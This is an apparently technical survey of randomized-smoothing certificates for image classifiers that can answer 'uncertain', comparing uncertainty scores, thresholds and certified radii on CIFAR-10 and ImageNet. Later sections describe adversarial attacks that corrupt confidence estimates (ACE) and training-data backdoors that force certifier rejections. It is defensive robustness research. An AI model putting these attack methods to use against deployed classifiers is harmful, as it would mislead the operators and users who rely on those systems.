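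The Clopper–Pearson bound does not cover the error of the approximation. Lin and colleagues bound this error only for small variations in the network's output, and only up to an unknown constant. Their results suggest that it can be very large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, with σ = 0.5, the method certifies 75.2% of images at radius 1.0, which would require A to win at least 97.7% of the real votes. If A did win that share, counting votes would easily certify these images at radius 0.5, where 84% is enough, but counting certified only 0.8% of images at that radius. The method's figures are not valid certificates for the smoothed classifier, and extending the method to an uncertain class would not make them valid.

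*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean image, then corrects its overconfidence. For each image in a calibration set, it compares the predicted share of the leading class with a lower bound from real votes. It then subtracts a fixed offset, large enough to cover nearly all the differences, from every later prediction. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of that of ordinary smoothing, with one pass through the network instead of up to 10,000. Preparing the training data takes so much computation that the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 inputs.

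Its failure probability is an average over inputs drawn from the same distribution as the calibration set, so an unusual image may be wrongly certified every time. An image altered by an attacker no longer comes from that distribution. The certified ball applies to the smoothed classifier, but the deployed system answers with the second network, whose output on an altered image may differ.

Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with altered inputs directly, using a certificate that is quick to compute, such as a test of whether the network's confidence on one noisy copy exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on calibration images so that the probability of approving an input whose prediction an attacker has flipped is at most α, averaged over future inputs. Smoothing bounds extend this limit to every perturbation of length up to r, so only the clean images need to resemble the calibration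 set.

They tested this on ImageNet with r = 0.14, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.05:

| Method | Inputs certified | Network passes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 70.1% | 2,000 |
| Cheap test alone | 56.1% | 51 |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects | 72.4% | 829 |

Only one of the 51 passes is for the certificate, and the other 50 choose the label, but the guarantee is much weaker. The 5% is a share of all inputs, and the test accepts 56.1% of them, so up to 8.9% of the accepted predictions could be wrong under attack. The errors may also be concentrated in one class or one kind of image, and the rate can exceed 5% for a particular calibration set.

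In principle, the last two methods could include an uncertain class. The second network in *RRISE* could learn the vote shares of f*, with separate offsets for p_A and p_A + p_v. The low-compute test could count a change to another ordinary class as an error, but not a change to "uncertain". Either version would need new calibration and would still give only an average guarantee. That may be enough for screening large numbers of ordinary images, but a claim that a particular stop sign cannot be classified as a yield sign still requires counting votes.

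## Choosing the uncertainty score and the threshold: what was measured

The new radii depend on the uncertainty score and the threshold θ. Däubener and colleagues compared three scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Nobody seems to have repeated their measurements, so nearly all the direct evidence comes from this one study.

### Three scores

All three scores use only the class probabilities that the network already computes for each noisy copy. Let π₁ be the largest of these probabilities and π₂ the second largest. (They describe a single copy, unlike the vote shares p_A, p_B and p_v.) The scores are:

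- entropy, −Σ π_c log π_c, summed over all classes c;
- negative top probability, −π₁;
- negative margin, −(π₁ − π₂).

The 2024 paper's formula for entropy omits the factor π_c, and its formula for the top-probability score omits the minus sign, which would make the most confident copies count as uncertain. The appendix shows that the experiments used the correct signs. The experiments did not include more elaborate scores, such as those from Monte Carlo dropout.

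### Models and images

Däubener and colleagues used published networks and did not retrain them. Their labels for the four kinds of base classifier are:

- RandSmooth, the noise-trained networks of Cohen and colleagues;
- SmoothAdv, the adversarially trained networks of Salman and colleagues;
- SmoothCCAT, a diffusion denoiser followed by a classifier with confidence-calibrated adversarial training;
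- SmoothViT, a diffusion denoiser followed by a vision transformer, a large image classifier.

The experiments covered four combinations of model and noise level on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet, with σ ranging from 0.25 to 0.5. They used 900 CIFAR-10 images and 1,000 ImageNet images, with α = 0.001 and 100,000 votes per image (10,000 for SmoothViT). One percentage point is therefore nine images on CIFAR-10 and ten on ImageNet.

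### Setting the threshold

The rule for θ comes from Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), who introduced confidence-calibrated training in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*. They reject an image when its top probability is below θ, and they set θ to reject at most 1% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. Because the calculation uses only clean images, θ does not depend on a particular attack. Raising the limit to 2% or 5% made the network only slightly more robust.

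Däubener and colleagues apply a similar limit after the vote. For each of roughly 1,000 validation images, they classified 1,000 noisy copies and took the label with the most votes. They started with no uncertain votes and lowered θ in small steps until accuracy fell below 99% of its original value, then kept the last θ before that point. The 1% limit is relative, so a classifier that is 78% accurate may lose 0.78 percentage points, or about eight images.

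A threshold that depends on so few images is imprecise. On the test images, the accuracy of SmoothViT with the margin score fell from 63.7% to 62.0%, a relative loss of 2.7%. (On ImageNet, the validation set takes every 55th image and the test set every 50th. If both start at the same image, they share about 90 images, which hardly matters for choosing a single number.)

The two rules limit different things. Under the rule of Stutz and colleagues, every low-confidence image counts as a rejection. After a vote, uncertain copies reduce accuracy only when they make the correct class lose its lead. In the contested input from the earlier sections, 13% of the copies are uncertain, but the answer is still A, so accuracy does not change.

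The table gives some of the resulting thresholds. A copy is uncertain if its top probability or margin is at or below the value shown, or its entropy is at or above that value.

| Model | Top probability | Entropy | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RandSmooth, σ = 0.25 | 0.39 | 1.545 | 0.109 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothCCAT, σ = 0.25 | 0.449 | 1.547 | 0.257 |
| ImageNet, RandSmooth, σ = 0.25 | 0.159 | 3.875 | 0.045 |
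| ImageNet, SmoothViT, σ = 0.5 | 0.160 | 4.704 | 0.047 |

These thresholds are lenient, so "confident" in the name of R_CC means much less than it does in ordinary speech. With RandSmooth on CIFAR-10, a copy whose top probability is 0.40 still counts as confident. An entropy of 1.545 equals that of an even split among 4.7 classes, and 4.704 equals that of an even split among 110.

### What each score treats as uncertain

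The scores can disagree about the same copy. The next table applies the thresholds for RandSmooth on CIFAR-10 to four made-up copies.

| Class probabilities | Top probability | Entropy | Margin | Uncertain under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48, 0.46, the rest spread over eight classes | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.02 | margin |
| 0.38, 0.26, 0.26, 0.10 | 0.38 | 1.30 | 0.12 | top probability |
| 0.45, the rest spread over nine classes | 0.45 | 1.90 | 0.39 | entropy |
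| 0.36, the rest spread over nine classes | 0.36 | 2.06 | 0.29 | top probability and entropy |

The first row matters most for R_NCL, which grows when copies that would have voted for B become uncertain. Where two classes meet, their probabilities are equal and the margin is zero, so the margin score always puts an uncertain strip between them. The other two scores may leave no strip. If only two classes are plausible, the top probability cannot fall below 0.5 and the entropy cannot exceed log 2 (about 0.69), so neither reaches its threshold for CIFAR-10.

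For two classes with a flat boundary, one can convert the margin threshold into a distance. Suppose log(π_A/π_B) changes by k per unit of distance across the boundary. The margin is then at most m within a distance of

(1/k) · log((1 + m)/(1 − m))

on either side, and R_NCL exceeds R by exactly this amount. With k = 10, a threshold of 0.109 adds 0.022 to the radius and one of 0.257 adds 0.053. A network whose confidence changes more abruptly has a larger k and gains less from the same threshold.

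### Certified accuracy with the entropy score

The main results use entropy as the uncertainty score. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent. At radius 0, R_CC and R_NCL give the same accuracy, which appears under "with v".

| Model and σ | r = 0: R | r = 0: with v | r = 0.4: R_CC | r = 0.4: R | r = 0.4: R_NCL | r = 0.8: R_CC | r = 0.8: R | r = 0.8: R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
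| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | | | |
| RandSmooth 0.25 | 74.78 | 73.67 | 47.89 | 48.11 | 48.89 | 21.56 | 21.67 | 21.89 |
| SmoothAdv 0.25 | 76.89 | 76.00 | 58.89 | 60.22 | 60.89 | 37.89 | 38.22 | 38.22 |
| SmoothCCAT 0.25 | 75.89 | 75.22 | 44.11 | 47.78 | 48.78 | 14.00 | 23.67 | 24.44 |
| SmoothCCAT 0.30 | 71.67 | 70.44 | 42.44 | 45.44 | 46.67 | 19.11 | 24.44 | 25.56 |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | | | |
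| RandSmooth 0.25 | 69.3 | 68.6 | 54.8 | 55.7 | 56.0 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| SmoothAdv 0.25 | 67.2 | 66.2 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 59.1 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| RandSmooth 0.5 | 61.1 | 60.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 52.2 | 43.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| SmoothAdv 0.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 52.3 | 52.7 | 52.7 | 45.7 | 46.2 | 46.5 |
| SmoothViT 0.5 | 60.3 | 59.5 | 49.4 | 50.2 | 50.6 | 38.2 | 38.5 | 38.8 |

Most of the differences are about a percentage point or less. Adding the uncertain class lowers accuracy on clean images by 0.5 to 1.2 points. At the radii tested, from 0 to 0.8, R_NCL certifies at most 1.7 percentage points more images than R. It sometimes certifies fewer, because g now outputs "uncertain" on a few clean images. When A wins both with and without the uncertain class, R_NCL is never smaller than R.

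SmoothCCAT is the exception. At radius 0.8 and σ = 0.25, its certified accuracy falls from 23.67% for R to 14.00% for R_CC, a net loss of 87 images from 213. So many fail because A needs 99.93% of the votes for this radius if v is the only rival. Seven uncertain copies in 10,000 are then enough to lose the certificate. With σ = 0.30, the limit is 38 in 10,000, and the loss is smaller.

An earlier section left open how a classifier with confidence-calibrated training would respond to random noise. The one in SmoothCCAT evidently becomes uncertain on some noisy copies of almost every image. This greatly reduces R_CC at large radii, while R_NCL is only 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than R at the positive radii tested.

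### Changes in the radius, by score

Däubener and colleagues also computed the relative change from R for each image and averaged these changes.

| Model and σ | Entropy: R_CC | Entropy: R_NCL | Top probability: R_CC | Top probability: R_NCL | Margin: R_CC | Margin: R_NCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | | |
| RandSmooth 0.25 | −2.67% | +3.86% | −3.82% | +6.66% | −9.0% | +14.27% |
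| SmoothAdv 0.25 | −2.40% | +2.19% | −3.85% | +4.55% | −7.44% | +10.66% |
| SmoothCCAT 0.25 | −10.80% | +6.36% | −9.66% | +8.14% | −14.38% | +15.52% |
| SmoothCCAT 0.30 | −8.60% | +13.67% | −9.83% | +17.33% | −11.75% | +20.93% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | | | |
| RandSmooth 0.25 | −1.22% | +1.03% | −1.09% | +1.62% | −4.98% | +9.17% |
| SmoothAdv 0.25 | −0.81% | +0.21% | −1.37% | +1.01% | −4.29% | +6.78% |
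| RandSmooth 0.5 | +0.49% | +1.56% | −0.56% | +2.23% | −3.74% | +9.57% |
| SmoothAdv 0.5 | −1.72% | +0.77% | −1.28% | +0.87% | −4.71% | +7.12% |
| SmoothViT 0.5 | −1.31% | +2.97% | −2.36% | +6.09% | −1.40% | +13.23% |

The margin gives the largest R_NCL for every model, and its percentage gain in R_NCL always exceeds its percentage loss in R_CC. It also always gives the highest certified accuracy for R_NCL. Its certified accuracy for R_CC is lower than the other scores' only for RandSmooth and SmoothAdv. Entropy and top probability often give almost identical certified accuracies.

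Entropy has smaller effects on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Däubener and colleagues attribute this to resolution, since the same noise hides more of a small picture. That is probably part of the reason, but the margin still raises R_NCL by 7% to 13% on the same ImageNet images. The entropy thresholds probably matter too, since they are so high that few copies reach them.

The comparison doesn't show which score is best. All three thresholds meet the same limit on lost accuracy, but they may produce very different numbers of uncertain votes. Labeling more copies uncertain tends to raise R_NCL and lower R_CC, and the margin does both for most models. A fairer test would vary θ for each score and compare R_NCL at equal values of R_CC.

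The percentages also look more impressive than the gains in certified accuracy, because an average of relative changes gives great weight to images whose original radius is tiny. If the radius grows from 0.02 to 0.06 for ten images in a hundred and stays the same for the rest, the average increase is 20%, yet no additional image is certified at radius 0.1. In real data, for SmoothCCAT with σ = 0.30 and entropy, R_NCL increased by an average of 13.67%, but certified accuracy rose by at most 1.7 points.

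The gains in R_NCL also matter only under a stricter voting rule than plurality. In the two-class example, the margin score's strip is symmetric, so under plurality it would add nothing to the guaranteed radius. Däubener and colleagues do not report accuracy under the majority rule. If the vote counts still exist, it can be computed without new network passes by counting the images on which the correct class has more than half of the votes.

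### How often R_CC exceeds R

R_CC rarely exceeds R, as noted earlier. The table gives each model's results when entropy is the uncertainty score, as percentages of the correctly classified images.

| Model and σ | R_CC larger | R_CC equal | R_CC smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RandSmooth 0.25 | 5.4 | 49.8 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv 0.25 | 2.2 | 66.7 | 31.1 |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothCCAT 0.25 | 6.5 | 6.8 | 86.8 |
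| CIFAR-10, SmoothCCAT 0.30 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, RandSmooth 0.25 | 1.5 | 85.6 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv 0.25 | 0.6 | 95.3 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet, RandSmooth 0.5 | 3.1 | 83.9 | 13.0 |
| ImageNet, SmoothAdv 0.5 | 0.7 | 85.4 | 13.9 |
| ImageNet, SmoothViT 0.5 | 6.1 | 68.9 | 25.0 |

The average relative change in R_CC was positive only for RandSmooth on ImageNet with σ = 0.5, at +0.49%. Even there, R_CC was larger than R for only 19 of 609 images and smaller for 79. A few large relative gains must have outweighed many small losses, so this average is weak evidence that an uncertain class improves R_CC.

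Some of the increases may also come from the estimation procedure, which certifies a larger radius when it can identify a runner-up. Suppose that, with σ = 0.25, A has 80% of the votes under f and two other classes have 10% each. Neither is clearly the runner-up, so the procedure uses its looser bound and estimates R at 0.207, although the exact value is 0.265. If the shares under f* are 79% for A, 11% for the uncertain class v and 5% for each of the others, v is clearly the runner-up, and the procedure estimates R_CC at 0.250, close to the exact value of 0.254. The estimated radius is therefore a fifth larger under f*, even though the exact radius is 4% smaller.

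One could find out how many of the reported increases are of this kind by recomputing both radii with separate bounds on every rival class. Among the images whose R_CC was smaller than R, more than half had no identifiable runner-up, and v was the runner-up in about a quarter of the rest.

### Moving the threshold

Däubener and colleagues repeated the SmoothAdv measurements with thresholds that allowed accuracy losses of 0.5%, 2% and 5%. As θ rises, fewer copies count as uncertain, and the certified accuracies for R_CC and R_NCL both approach the one for R, as the formulas predict. The scores still differed visibly at all three settings, so the differences do not depend on the 1% limit alone.

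The threshold of 0.9 on top probability, which Khilji and colleagues took from the code of Lai and colleagues, is much stricter. With the same network and noise level, it removed on average 51% of the copies of CIFAR-10 images but 65% of the copies of the similar CIFAR-10.1 images. A threshold that lowers accuracy only slightly on one set of images may therefore make g uncertain much more often on another.

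Their test is the closest thing to a follow-up. They found a loss in certified accuracy, but this does not contradict the gains in R_NCL, because they certified R_AB, which gives no credit for uncertain votes.

### Unfamiliar images

An uncertainty score might also help with images that belong to none of the classes the network knows. Däubener and colleagues tested this with RandSmooth and the margin score, comparing 200 CIFAR-100 pictures of telephones and keyboards with ordinary CIFAR-10 images. On the unfamiliar pictures, "uncertain" won the vote more often, was the runner-up more often, and more often received at least one vote. The other CIFAR-10 models gave similar results.

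This was an easy test, because Däubener and colleagues chose the two classes to be clearly different from anything in CIFAR-10. For ImageNet they used ImageNet-O, a harder set of images from outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For most models the results hardly differed between unfamiliar and familiar images, but SmoothViT more often had at least some uncertain votes on the unfamiliar ones. They suggest that the noise may destroy the small details that make these images unusual.

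The study concludes that the smoothed classifier becomes more robust to unfamiliar data without any drawback. The CIFAR results support this only for obviously unfamiliar images, and the study does not compare the method with simpler ones, such as rejecting an image when the leading class has a low vote share.

### Choosing for a deployed system

The choice of score depends on which errors matter. If a confident mistake is the main danger and the system uses the majority rule, the margin is the best supported of the three. If the system has to keep answering under attack, R_CC matters more, and entropy or top probability usually reduces it less. For SmoothViT, however, the margin reduced R_CC no more than top probability did and raised R_NCL about twice as much, so all three are worth measuring on the network one intends to use. One can compute them from the same noisy copies, provided that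 one chooses among them on separate validation images.

Däubener and colleagues count "uncertain" as a wrong answer when measuring accuracy, whereas Stutz and colleagues report errors only among the images that the network accepts. On CIFAR-10, rejection lowered the error rate of Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated network from 10.1% to 6.7%. An operator who can pass rejected images to a person needs the error rate among accepted images and the share of images rejected, because overall accuracy does not show how many wrong answers the uncertain class prevents.

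If a system uses the majority rule, one should also repeat the search for θ under that rule. Uncertain votes would then reduce accuracy once they bring the correct class down to half of the votes, even if it still leads. The same 1% limit would probably allow fewer uncertain votes than it did under plurality, and the increase in R_NCL would be smaller than the published figures.

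## Attacks on uncertainty: which ones each radius covers

When a system can reject inputs, an attacker can do more than change a label. A guarantee may have to rule out any of these outcomes:

- a confident wrong answer, which is what ordinary adversarial attacks aim for;
- the rejection of an input that the system would otherwise answer correctly;
- a confident answer to an input that the system gets wrong or ought to reject.

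Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, call an attack that raises uncertainty an underconfidence attack and one that lowers it an overconfidence attack. In their medical example, a doctor spends extra time on tumour outlines that the model marks as uncertain, so an underconfidence attack creates needless work. In another example, police use a program to count people in a crowd, and an overconfidence attack could make them trust a count that poor lighting made far too low.

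### How little it takes to corrupt a confidence score

*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which makes a network more confident in its wrong predictions and less confident in its correct ones without changing the predicted class. For each image, ACE computes which way each input value should move to raise the network's confidence. It moves every value that way by a small step ε if the prediction is wrong, and the opposite way if the prediction is correct. Whenever the step would change the predicted class, ACE halves ε and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so an operator who monitors only accuracy would not notice the attack.

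The attacker has to know which predictions are correct, or guess with another good model. Some attackers would not need to do either. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of someone who wants to bankrupt a loan company and raises the model's confidence in every "approve".

The area under the risk-coverage curve measures the damage. It is the error rate among the images accepted, most confident first, averaged over every possible share of accepted images and here multiplied by 1,000. For a ResNet50 network on ImageNet, with ε = 0.005 and an attacker who had full access to the network, the area rose from 69.9 to 555.4, while accuracy stayed at 76.01%. The average error rate among accepted images therefore rose from 7% to 56%. Accepting images at random would have given 24%, so under attack, selecting images by confidence was much worse than selecting them at random.

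Even ε = 0.0005 raised the area to 269, which is worse than random acceptance. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by that amount moves it an l2 distance of only 0.19. Smoothing can certify distances of this size. Däubener and colleagues found that a noise-trained ImageNet network, with σ = 0.25 and entropy as the score, answered 61.5% of test images correctly with an R_CC of at least 0.2. However, Galil and El-Yaniv attacked unsmoothed networks, so their results do not show how much ACE would damage a smoothed classifier.

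Training a network to reject inputs did not prevent the damage either. SelectiveNet has a separate selection output that learns which inputs to accept. On CIFAR-10, ACE raised one SelectiveNet's error rate on accepted images from 0.67% to 8.29%, with the share of accepted images held fixed. The attack did slightly more harm when it targeted the class probabilities than when it targeted the selection output.

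Ledda and colleagues tested overconfidence attacks on more elaborate uncertainty scores. They mixed CIFAR-10 images with perturbed images from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had never seen. Without perturbations, the scores picked out the unfamiliar images adequately. With large enough perturbations, several methods rejected the familiar images first. Ensembles of separately trained networks were the easiest to manipulate, despite their good reputation for estimating uncertainty.

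### Adversarial training is only a partial defence

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues argue in *On the robustness of adversarial training against uncertainty attacks* (2025) that a network that resists changes of class also resists changes of confidence. With two classes, entropy is highest on the decision boundary, so an attack that cannot reach the boundary cannot push entropy to its maximum. They also prove, in a simplified setting, that adversarial training makes a network less confident, and conclude that an overconfidence attack must then raise confidence by a larger amount.

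Neither argument is conclusive for a system with a rejection threshold. An underconfidence attack only has to reach the threshold, which may lie well short of the decision boundary. And if a network is less confident on every image, an operator who wants to keep the same number of correct answers has to set a more lenient threshold, which removes at least part of the extra distance the attacker must cover.

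Their experiments support a modest version of the claim. For each image, they searched for the lowest and highest entropy an attacker could produce and called the difference the uncertainty span. On a task that labels every pixel, the average span was 2.64 for an undefended network and 0.25 for an adversarially trained one, out of a possible 3.04. The two networks also had different architectures, so training may not explain the whole difference. For eight adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, the average span was still between 1.35 and 2.27. These spans are lower bounds, since a stronger attack might have found a wider range.

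Higher accuracy under attack can also come with a worse confidence ranking. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared seven training methods on the same networks. Its main measure of uncertainty is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and wrong, averaged over every possible acceptance rate, so lower is better. Ordinary adversarial training reached 68.05% accuracy, averaged over clean and attacked images, and scored 7.85. IKL-AT, a newer method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, raised accuracy to 69.90% but scored 8.00.

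These averages reflect both how many errors a network makes and how well its confidence separates them from correct answers. On attacked images alone, IKL-AT scored better, for example 11.27 instead of 12.32 with the simplest data augmentation. If a share e of the answers is wrong and the errors are accepted last, the score is e²/2. Subtracting this from the actual score and dividing by e(1 − e) gives the chance that a wrong answer looks more confident than a correct one. By this calculation, the network made fewer errors on attacked images with IKL-AT, as accuracy rose from 51.6% to 56.2%, but the errors were harder to filter out, as the chance rose from 2.5% to 6.8%.

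Another existing method, TRADES-AWP, avoided the trade-off and improved both averages, to 70.29% and 7.68. Sournac and colleagues' proposed training method reached 71.84% and 6.52. All these results are empirical, and a better attack could change them.

### Matching the radii to the attacker's goal

Certificates avoid that problem, but each covers only some starting predictions and attack goals. A high R_CC protects against "all attacks including possible uncertainty attacks", as Däubener and colleagues write, but only for inputs that the classifier answers correctly and confidently before the attack.

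| Answer on the clean input | What the attacker wants | Radius that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct class | A wrong class | R_AB under plurality, σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_B) under majority |
| Correct class | "Uncertain" | R_CC |
| "Uncertain" | Any class | Stays-uncertain radius, derived below |
| Wrong class | The same wrong class | None |

In the last row, g already returns a confident error, so the attacker doesn't need to perturb the input. A large R_CC then guarantees only that the error persists. Preventing such errors requires a better base classifier or a stricter threshold.

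### Keeping a rejected input rejected

None of the radii in the earlier sections covers an input that g rejects on the clean image. An attacker may want such an input accepted, for instance a photograph of an object that the network has never seen. The missing guarantee follows directly from the smoothing theorem, which Cohen and colleagues proved for any set of labels. One simply applies it to f* with v as the winner. If p_top is the largest share of any ordinary class, g keeps answering "uncertain" under plurality within

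R_v = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_v) − Φ⁻¹(p_top)).

Suppose that σ = 0.25 and that v has 70% of the votes, A 20% and B 10%. Then

R_v = 0.125 × (0.524 + 0.842) ≈ 0.171.

If v leads by only 45% to 40%, R_v is 0.016, and a tiny perturbation may be enough to get the input accepted.

The majority rule protects rejected inputs better. Under it, g answers "uncertain" unless some class has more than half of the votes, which cannot happen within a radius of σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_top). This radius is 0.210 for the input with 70% uncertain votes and 0.063 for the one with 45%. The rule also covers inputs where v does not lead but no class has a majority.

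CERTIFY can estimate R_v if it is run on f* with v treated like any other label. With 70,000 of 100,000 votes for v and α = 0.001, this gives a radius of 0.128. That is less than 0.171 because CERTIFY treats all the other votes as if they went to one class. Using a separate upper bound for each class would recover most of the difference.

R_v can also help explain a rejection after the fact. If g rejects an image and R_v is 0.17, g would also have rejected every image less than 0.17 away. An attacker limited to perturbations shorter than 0.17 therefore did not cause the rejection, because g would have rejected the original image too.

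Like R_NCL, R_v can be large even when the classifier is not useful. If a classifier labels every point uncertain, no perturbation can undo its rejections. A large R_v is useful on unfamiliar images and on images that f would misclassify, but on an image that f would classify correctly, it only makes an unnecessary rejection harder to undo.

### A limit on accepted errors

ACE mixes several goals, so no single radius describes its possible effect on a whole system. On a labelled test set, however, one can limit the total damage. Let p_t be the share of the true class and p_w the largest share of any wrong class. Under plurality, g cannot return a wrong class as long as either the true class or v has more votes than every wrong class. This holds within

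(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(max(p_t, p_v)) − Φ⁻¹(p_w)).

The formula gives R_AB when the true class wins on the clean image. When v wins, it gives at least R_v, and more if the true class is the strongest ordinary class. In the example with 70% uncertain votes, if A is the true class, no wrong class can win within a radius of 0.226, although g may start to answer A beyond 0.171. When a wrong class wins on the clean image, the result is negative, which means no protection. Under the majority rule, the corresponding radius is σΦ⁻¹(1 − p_w).

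Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, 600 have a correct answer and an R_CC above 0.2, while 100 are not protected against a wrong answer at that distance. The other 300 may end up correct or rejected, but not wrong. In the worst case, an attacker turns all 100 into confident errors and gets the 300 rejected, so the error rate among accepted images is 100 out of 700, or about 14%. Apart from sampling error, no attack on the smoothed classifier with perturbations of length up to 0.2 can raise this error rate further, whether or not it resembles ACE.

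### Forcing the sampled vote to abstain

An attacker can also cause sampling abstention, which R_CC does not rule out. R_CC applies to the exact vote shares, and near its edge the leading label may be only slightly ahead. As Cohen and colleagues concede, g still returns A when the vote is this close, but the prediction procedure PREDICT usually abstains. At a split of 51% to 49%, with 1,000 votes and α = 0.001, PREDICT would abstain in more than 99% of runs.

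Near ties are much rarer on ordinary images. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 votes, 4% with 1,000, and 1% with 10,000. These rates are for clean images, so they do not show what an attacker could achieve.

Ruling out forced abstention requires a guarantee that A keeps a comfortable share of the votes. The shift inequality provides one: A's share stays at or above a chosen level q within

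σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q)).

With q = 0.5, this is the ordinary radius under the majority rule. Raising q above 0.5 reduces that radius by σΦ⁻¹(q), regardless of A's original share.

The right q depends on how many votes the system draws. With 100 votes and α = 0.001, A needs at least 67 to pass the majority test. If its exact share is 0.77, it gets that many in about 99% of runs. A result that passes the majority test also passes the plurality test. The next table gives suitable values of q for other numbers of votes, and the resulting radii at σ = 0.25 for the two worked inputs with an uncertain class.

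| Votes per prediction | Required share q | Contested input | Clear input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.77 | 0 | 0.253 |
| 1,000 | 0.59 | 0.128 | 0.381 |
| 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.166 | 0.419 |
| Unlimited | 0.50 | 0.185 | 0.438 |

With 100 votes, the contested input has no protection against forced abstention, because A starts with exactly 77%. The clear input loses more than 40% of its radius. With 10,000 votes, each radius shrinks by about 0.02, so drawing more votes at prediction time removes most of the weakness.

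Requiring a fixed share for A is stricter than necessary, because A only needs a plurality. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying that A stays ahead of every other class by some margin. They do not work out the formula, but it follows from the shift inequalities. The radius is the r at which the lowest possible share of A minus the highest possible share of its strongest rival equals the margin. With 1,000 votes, a margin of 0.18 is enough for PREDICT to answer in about 99% of runs. For the contested input, where v is the strongest rival, that margin is guaranteed up to a radius of 0.175, which is larger than the 0.128 in the table but smaller than the R_CC of 0.233.

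A system could instead keep drawing votes until one class clearly leads, using a statistical test that remains valid when the results are checked repeatedly. The attacker can then make the system waste computation instead of forcing it to abstain. Reliably separating 51% from 49% takes about 79,000 votes, even in a single test of fixed size. That would take about two minutes per image on the ImageNet network that needed 0.15 seconds for 100 votes.

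The opposite shift inequality matters when a system shows a person the vote share as a measure of confidence. An attacker may want to make a doubtful answer look certain without changing it. A vote share of p stays at or below q for any perturbation of size up to σ(Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p)). If a wrong class has 60% of the votes and σ = 0.25, raising its share to 90% takes a perturbation of at least 0.257. Smaller perturbations therefore cannot make the wrong answer look certain to a person who trusts only shares above 90%.

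### What a forced rejection costs

Whether forced rejection is a nuisance or a serious failure depends on what happens to the rejected input. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, studied systems that check each prediction with a certifier and pass it to a fallback when the check fails. The fallback may be a simpler model, a fixed rule or a person. If the system rejects a share a of its inputs, its average usefulness is

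u_total = (1 − a) · u_model + a · u_fallback,

and its average cost is

c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback.

The system always runs the model first, so every input requires the model's full computation. Suppose the model is right 95% of the time, and a simpler fallback that handles rejected inputs is right 70% of the time. With 2% of inputs rejected, the system is right 94.5% of the time. If an attacker raises the rejection rate to 50%, the system's accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though neither component has become less accurate.

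A human fallback may keep the answers accurate, but it can be too slow. Lorenz and colleagues note that a person takes at least seconds to make a decision that a model makes in milliseconds. They describe an app store that sends doubtful programs to human reviewers. An attacker who plants a trigger in a widely used software library could flood the reviewers with harmless programs and delay new releases and updates. In a self-driving car, a sticker on a road sign could repeatedly force the driver to take over.

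Their own attacks begin during training, when the attacker adds randomly labelled images with a small white square in one corner to the training data. The network then behaves normally on images without the square, but its predictions on images with the square become too unstable to certify. On handwritten digits, poisoned images amounting to 1% of the training data reduced the share of certifiable predictions on marked images from 88.3% to 15.6% for one ordinary network, at a perturbation limit of 0.02 per pixel. For a network trained to be certifiable at a limit of 0.05, the share fell only from 94.8% to 93.6%.

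The experiments used certifiers that calculate bounds layer by layer, not randomized smoothing, but the same limitation applies to R_CC. A smoothing certificate applies to the network as it is, including any hidden trigger, so a trigger shorter than R_CC cannot change the answer. Turning the white square's 16 pixels from black to white has an l2 length of 4, far beyond the radii discussed here, so certificates on clean images would not reveal the trigger.

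R_CC helps plan the fallback's capacity for attacks within the radius. For the noise-trained ImageNet network with σ = 0.25, the certified accuracy for R_CC was 68.6% at radius 0 and 54.8% at radius 0.4. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.4 could therefore take away the correct answer on at most 13.8% of images. That could mean 1,380 extra human reviews a day, or 11.5 hours of work, for a service that handles 10,000 such images a day and spends 30 seconds on each review. For the CIFAR-10 model with confidence-calibrated training and σ = 0.25, the corresponding loss is 31.1% of images, so its abstentions could add many more reviews under attack.

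Reviewers also spend time on wrong answers that an attacker turns into rejections. A full estimate of the workload should therefore count every image whose R_CC is too small, whether its answer is right or wrong, as well as the images that g already rejects. The attacker may be able to alter only some of the inputs. If they can alter 5% of them, the service above would face at most 500 extra reviews a day.

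## Other ways to certify a classifier that may refuse to answer

Certifying one image by smoothing can take 100,000 passes through the network, and the certificate still has a small chance of being false. Some methods for classifiers that can refuse to answer need no sampling. Others still add noise but guarantee something other than a single label, such as a confidence value or a set of labels that contains the true one.

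### Refusing near a decision boundary

A network computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) limit how fast these scores can change. For each class i, they compute a Lipschitz constant K_i, which means the score y_i changes by at most K_i per unit of l2 distance in the input.

Suppose A has the highest score. Within a distance r, its score can fall by at most K_A·r, and the score of class i can rise by at most K_i·r. The network gets one extra output,

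y_⊥ = the largest value of y_i + (K_i + K_A)·r over all classes i other than A,

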